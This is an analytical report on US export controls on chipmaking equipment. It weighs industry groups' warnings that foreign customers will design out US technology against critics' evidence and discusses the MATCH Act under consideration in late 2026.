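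SEMI predicted more lost sales after August 2020 and said that non-US customers would call for US technology to be designed out, but it has said much less in public since. In November 2020 it advised BIS against new unilateral controls on most chipmaking equipment and materials because companies outside the United States already sold comparable technology (SEMI, *Bureau of Industry and Security*). It also filed the response to the October 2022 rules that Cooney later defended, but no public copy seems to be available, and there is no sign of SEMI filings on the 2023 or 2024 rules. When BIS issued the October 2023 rules, SEMI (2023) mentioned "the risks of unilateral and broad controls" and promised to keep evaluating the consequences, but did not mention design-out. SEMI may have said less partly because some of its Japanese and European members stand to gain when customers avoid American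 machines.

### A request for measurement

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) filed comments on 28 February 2025 on the December 2024 rules, which applied foreign direct product rules to chipmaking equipment. It returned to the subject on 14 March in its filing on the January rule for chip manufacturers, where it asked the Commerce Department for a "comprehensive evaluation" of past restrictions on chip technology. The review would assess whether the restrictions had achieved their aims, whether other policies might work better, and how far customers around the world had designed out US technology and replaced it with products from foreign competitors outside US controls. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025) brought the request wider notice in April.

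SIA says in the filing that many customers are already leaving US chip suppliers, and a page later it asks the government to find out how many US products those customers have replaced. The request suggests that SIA had no estimate it was ready to publish, but it is consistent with the claim, because an industry can notice a trend before anyone has measured it.

SIA's members are probably better placed than the government to compile a list of lost orders in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, with the reason each customer gave. SIA told BIS in 2023 that the US government had no systematic data on the controls' economic effects, and that trade associations could compile anonymous information from their members. Such a list would answer many of the doubts about the argument without identifying anyone.

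### What Neuffer said

John Neuffer, who led SIA throughout these years, was more cautious about design-out in his public statements than SIA was in its filings. He focused more on supply chains and lost sales than on customers removing US technology. In May 2020, he said that the first Huawei rule might disrupt the supply chain but seemed less damaging than the broader versions BIS had considered. When BIS widened the rule in August, he said that it would significantly disrupt the US chip industry and objected to the administration's sudden change of approach.

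SIA did not attribute its statements on the next two sets of rules to any individual. Its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022) asked the government to work with international partners and "help level the playing field". A year later, SIA warned about customers looking elsewhere.

Neuffer was much blunter in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), he said the industry was "deeply disappointed" that the government was rushing out such a large change, and warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". This complaint is somewhat different, because the diffusion rule limited direct US sales to many countries. A customer in one of them might turn to another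 supplier because it could not get enough American chips, whether or not it cared about US jurisdiction. SIA's formal comments that April, *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), also objected to the lack of formal consultation with industry.

Neuffer no longer leads SIA. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *John Neuffer to Retire as SIA President and CEO* (2026) announced his departure in January 2026, and I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reported that Michael Robbins would take over on 1 October. Robbins came from the trade association for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, whose members include defence companies. I-Connect007 noted that Robbins gave SIA's response to the remote-access rule in November.

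### What the associations want instead

The Semiconductor Industry Association's (SIA's) main request is for allied governments to adopt matching controls. In January 2023 it was particularly concerned about the limits on what Americans could do to support advanced chip factories in China. SIA wanted the allies to put similar limits on their own citizens and companies, and argued that Dutch and Japanese law already gave those governments the power.

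If the allies refused, SIA wanted BIS to license US companies to supply civil customers in China with anything they could readily get from non-US suppliers "in both quantity and quality". This would do little harm to security where the foreign product is as good, since the Chinese factory would get it anyway. Deciding when it is as good would be harder, because an American toolmaker has a strong incentive to describe its Japanese rival's machine as comparable. BIS would need engineers who could tell whether it was.

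SIA also asked BIS to publish important rules as proposals first and to allow time before they take effect. This would help catch problems like the uncounted dummy transistors. It would also give Chinese buyers time to stock up on whatever BIS was about to restrict, a drawback that SIA does not consider in its filing. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments Affiliates Rule* (2025), which addresses the rule for companies owned by listed firms, SIA again asked BIS to avoid unilateral controls and to give companies enough time to comply.

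SEMI wants much the same in more general terms. *Trade & Export Control* calls for narrow, multilateral controls and a chance for industry to comment before rules take effect. SEMI's US policy priorities for 2026 include early engagement with industry, coordination with allies, and continued support for public-private research. Coordination could mean tighter controls in Japan and the Netherlands or looser ones in the United States, and SEMI's members would probably disagree about which they wanted.

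## The case against the warning, and the evidence on each side

Supporters of strict controls agree with SIA that allied governments should match US rules, but they disagree about what to do if the allies refuse. SIA would have the US government license US companies to sell whatever Chinese customers can already buy elsewhere, while supporters of strict controls would extend US rules to the allies' companies.

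### The critics and Kevin Wolf

Chris McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, gave a House subcommittee a detailed version of the critics' case. McGuire is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and worked on export control policy at the White House and the State Department, so the testimony partly defends policies McGuire helped develop. It begins with the argument that chipmaking machines are hard to copy. Five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan hold 80% to 85% of the world market. A factory with only Chinese machines could probably make nothing better than a 90-nanometre chip, a type dating from 2004. By McGuire's count, China's best factories were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by November 2025.

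McGuire thinks foreign toolmakers have almost no way to design around the December 2024 rules, which can cover a machine because of one chip inside it. Every modern machine contains advanced chips, which nobody can make without US technology. A toolmaker would therefore have to remove US technology from the whole chip supply chain. McGuire calls this "effectively impossible" and says China is the only country attempting it.

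David Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, disputes how the industry counts its losses. Feith is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another think tank, and was senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council. He considers US chip sales in China a poor measure of success because good American chips help Chinese AI and cloud companies compete with American rivals in other countries. BCG's 2020 model leaves out this effect and treats chip sales to Chinese customers only as adding to US revenue and research.

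Kevin Wolf shares much of the critics' aim but expects their methods to become less effective over time. He ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama and is now a trade lawyer at Akin. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, argues that unilateral controls nearly always work at first, because US companies are so strong in this industry, and then lose their effect at a rate that depends on the technology. Such controls give both US companies and their foreign competitors a reason to develop products outside the United States. Even where a foreign direct product rule applies, Wolf says, foreign manufacturers "can eventually design out US-origin content". Controls that the main producer countries impose together do not lose their effect in this way.

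Wolf also accepts that every chip in the world depends on equipment derived from US technology. So he and McGuire disagree less about whether a foreign company could escape the rules today than about whether it could in ten or fifteen years, and neither gives a date.

SIA and SEMI also represent companies that would lose much of their China business under the controls McGuire wants. The three largest US toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, and China provided about 40% of revenue at every major equipment maker, according to McGuire. Wolf advises many US companies but states in the testimony that the views are personal.

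Critics also dispute Wolf's faith in joint controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that such regimes grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect, and that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Joint controls may therefore fail to block some sales. But companies in a country that defects can sell their products as they are, so they still have little reason to remove the American parts.

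### Did the controls cause Chinese replacement?

SIA's January 2024 filings pointed out that Chinese toolmakers won 47.25% of equipment tenders in China from January to August 2023. But McGuire puts their share of the Chinese equipment market that year at 14%, and of the world market at 3.2%.

Both figures can be right, because a share of tenders is different from a share of spending. Suppose a factory issues tenders for nine cleaning machines at $3 million each and one lithography machine at $60 million. If Chinese companies win five of the cleaning tenders, they have won half the tenders but only 17% of the spending. Chinese firms are strongest in the cheaper and less demanding machines, so the tender figure probably overstates their progress. But they are gaining quickly. McGuire says their market share more than doubled between 2020 and 2023.

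The cause is harder to establish. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and launched Made in China 2025 the following year, well before the restrictions on Huawei. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours strict controls, makes this point and describes self-reliance as a long-standing Communist Party doctrine. Feith adds that China achieved dominance or self-sufficiency in solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and drones without comparable US controls to push it.

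Those examples show that China does not need export controls as a motive, but they don't show that the controls made no difference. A factory manager in Wuhan who could buy freely from Lam had little commercial reason to try an unproven Chinese machine, whatever the planners in Beijing wanted. Once Washington might cut off Lam's machines and spare parts, the manager had a commercial reason to want a Chinese supplier. This is the precautionary switching that BCG modelled, and the threat of a cutoff quite plausibly gave many companies a business reason to pursue a government target they had ignored.

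Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to Chinese customers. By April 2026 none had arrived. Feith suggests that Chinese resistance may be as much the reason as US licensing conditions, since some officials in Beijing may want Chinese AI companies to depend on Huawei. If so, lifting a control does not necessarily bring customers back. SIA could answer, also plausibly, that Beijing learned from earlier controls not to rely on American chips, in which case the damage would be permanent.

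ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, predicted in October 2026 that new US restrictions on its machines would speed up Chinese development of competing ones, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. ASML would lose sales under those restrictions, so it isn't a neutral source, but it knows its Chinese competitors well. One contributor to *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), goes further and calls the controls a "self-inflicted wound" that makes China more independent.

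Another CSIS publication, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), takes a position between the two camps. It concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting US leadership, and recommends targeted restrictions combined with sustained investment in American innovation. Such a delay is compatible with China replacing foreign technology faster. China might make fewer advanced chips this decade because it lacks foreign machines, but have better machines of its own next decade because it had to build them.

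The breadth of the controls probably matters a good deal. McGuire wants to ban sales to China of every machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size used in all advanced factories and many that make older chips. This would stop Chinese factories from buying foreign machines under the pretext of making ordinary chips. It would also give Chinese toolmakers most of the home market for the machines they are closest to mastering, as SIA warned about broad controls in 2024. To counter this, McGuire would cut those toolmakers off from foreign components at the same time. They still buy many of these components from Japan, one of the two largest suppliers along with the United States, so his plan depends on Japanese cooperation or on US rules that cover Japanese parts.

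### Are companies outside China removing US technology?

Sales figures show that foreign toolmakers have gained from US restrictions. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that US firms could not supply, according to a congressional investigation that McGuire cites. Their total revenue from China grew by only 50%. The growth was heavily concentrated among the customers closed to US firms, as we would expect if SIA is right.

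Part of that growth took no sales from US companies, though, because none of them makes lithography machines like ASML's. Chinese factories bought 90 immersion lithography machines from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Tokyo Electron competes much more directly with Lam and Applied Materials, so its sales are a better guide to what they lost. In 2024, Tokyo Electron sold more than $5.5 billion of equipment in China and ASML sold more than $11.5 billion. The three big US toolmakers together sold more than those two combined.

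US companies also kept selling to some restricted customers. McGuire reports that five Chinese factories now under comprehensive US controls were among the top 30 customers of every major US, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. This was partly because a gap in the rules let companies sell certain machines to listed factories from subsidiaries abroad until December 2024.

None of this shows that anyone removed US technology from a product. When Tokyo Electron wins an order that Lam had to refuse, its machine may contain the same American parts as before. McGuire says that advanced machines from both ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on components that only US firms make. A larger order for Tokyo Electron could bring more business to its American component suppliers, even though Lam loses the sale.

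Wolf's testimony contains the same two claims, with stronger evidence for one than the other. Wolf argues that US restrictions on particular buyers, uses and services were quickly becoming ineffective in 2024 because no other country had adopted them, and the congressional sales figures support this. Wolf also predicts that foreign manufacturers will eventually remove US content and tools, but he infers this from their incentives, and neither he nor SIA names a company that has done it.

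The lack of examples offers limited reassurance because the companies best able to redesign their machines have had little reason to. The December 2024 rules exempt goods from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. ASML can therefore sell machines containing American chips to many Chinese factories with only the Dutch government's permission. South Korea and Taiwan have no such exemption, so their smaller toolmakers would most likely be the first to remove American chips.

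McGuire's evidence that the extraterritorial rules work is open to a similar doubt. US toolmakers sold less to restricted Chinese factories in the three months after the December 2024 rules, which suggests that the rules closed the gap for overseas subsidiaries. But three months is far too short for a foreign company to redesign a machine. McGuire also notes that toolmakers often design machines to take interchangeable components from several suppliers. An American pump or power unit may therefore be fairly easy to replace with a Japanese one, but the chips are the main obstacle to designing out US technology.

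SIA's satellite precedent is more useful because it involves a specific company that did redesign its product. In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites and their parts onto its list of military goods. A European satellite with even one listed American part then needed US permission to go abroad for launch, and the US government would not allow a launch in China. Thales Alenia Space, a Franco-Italian manufacturer, responded with a satellite that it advertised as free of such parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites.

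Thales Alenia Space, a third-country supplier, designed out US technology to escape US jurisdiction and won business by doing so. This was harder than its advertising suggested, and by 2013 the company had given up the product, after it emerged that American suppliers had described some controlled parts as uncontrolled. Thales Alenia Space only had to replace parts, whereas a toolmaker today would also need chips made without US machines.

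The cost to the US satellite industry is still in dispute. American manufacturers' share of commercial orders fell after 1999, and industry groups blamed the controls. But the telecoms bust reduced demand at about the same time, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. The market was also tiny. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, one contract moves a country's share by five percentage points. The precedent is therefore good evidence that design-out happens, but it gives little indication of how much it costs.

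### The MATCH Act

Congress is now considering whether to extend US rules to the Dutch and Japanese companies that are currently exempt. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act has Republican and Democratic sponsors in both chambers. As introduced, the bill would require US agencies to ask allied governments for countrywide controls on specified chipmaking equipment and for licence requirements on supplying or servicing machines at specified Chinese factories.

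The agencies would have 60 days to identify the equipment and factories, and the Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. If an ally did not agree in time, the United States would apply its own rules to that ally's companies, using those companies' dependence on American technology as the legal basis.

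The sponsors say this would end a disadvantage for US firms. Servicing is the clearest example. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam may not service equipment in the restricted factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. McGuire believes China probably could not keep its ASML lithography machines running without ASML's help. ASML might design American parts out of its next model, but that would not exempt the machines already in China, since it can hardly remove the American parts from those.

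McGuire offers the 2022 controls on Russia as a model. The United States applied its rules widely and exempted countries that adopted equivalent ones. But those allies already wanted to punish Russia for invading Ukraine. Wolf, who often speaks at export control conferences in allied countries, found in 2024 that most people there did not see the security case for the China controls. One typical comment was "North Korea is a threat. China is a market."

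The response to the MATCH Act has been much closer to Wolf's experience. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote directly to Congress, arguing that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

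Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's account of reporting by Politico, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that Europe's existing controls were effective and did not leak. Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML's optics, warned of disruption to chip supply chains.

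Chip buyers face a cost too. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* points out that China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML equipment. Abruptly cutting off their supply of machines or servicing would reduce their output during a memory shortage and raise prices for American data centres and electronics companies.

The MATCH Act is least likely to encourage design-out if the allies give in to its threat and adopt matching controls. If the Netherlands does so, ASML will gain nothing by removing American parts. If the Netherlands refuses and the United States imposes its own rules, ASML will for the first time have a strong reason to remove them.

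Even then, ASML might decide that redesigning its machines was not worth it. It expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, roughly half the share of two years earlier, so it has less business there to protect. It would also need replacements for components that only American firms make. The critics are probably right that ASML could not do this within the life of one machine. A company planning a new generation of machines for the late 2030s might reach a different conclusion, especially now that European governments treat US jurisdiction as a question of sovereignty.

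The bill also puts SIA in an awkward position. The negotiations would seek the matching allied controls that SIA has requested since 2023, but if they fail, the bill would extend the extraterritorial rules that SIA says drive customers away. SEMI's members are likely to be divided, since Lam would welcome a rule that stopped Tokyo Electron from servicing factories Lam cannot enter.

The MATCH Act was close to passing in early December 2026. In July, sources expected it to go into the Senate's annual defence bill along with two bills on AI chips, according to a news report reproduced by Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,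 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed to go into the defence package.

The version agreed in negotiations keeps the 150 days but drops an earlier draft's outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China. ASML and other companies would instead need US permission to service them. As of 4 December, the final text of the defence package had not appeared, and neither chamber had voted on it.
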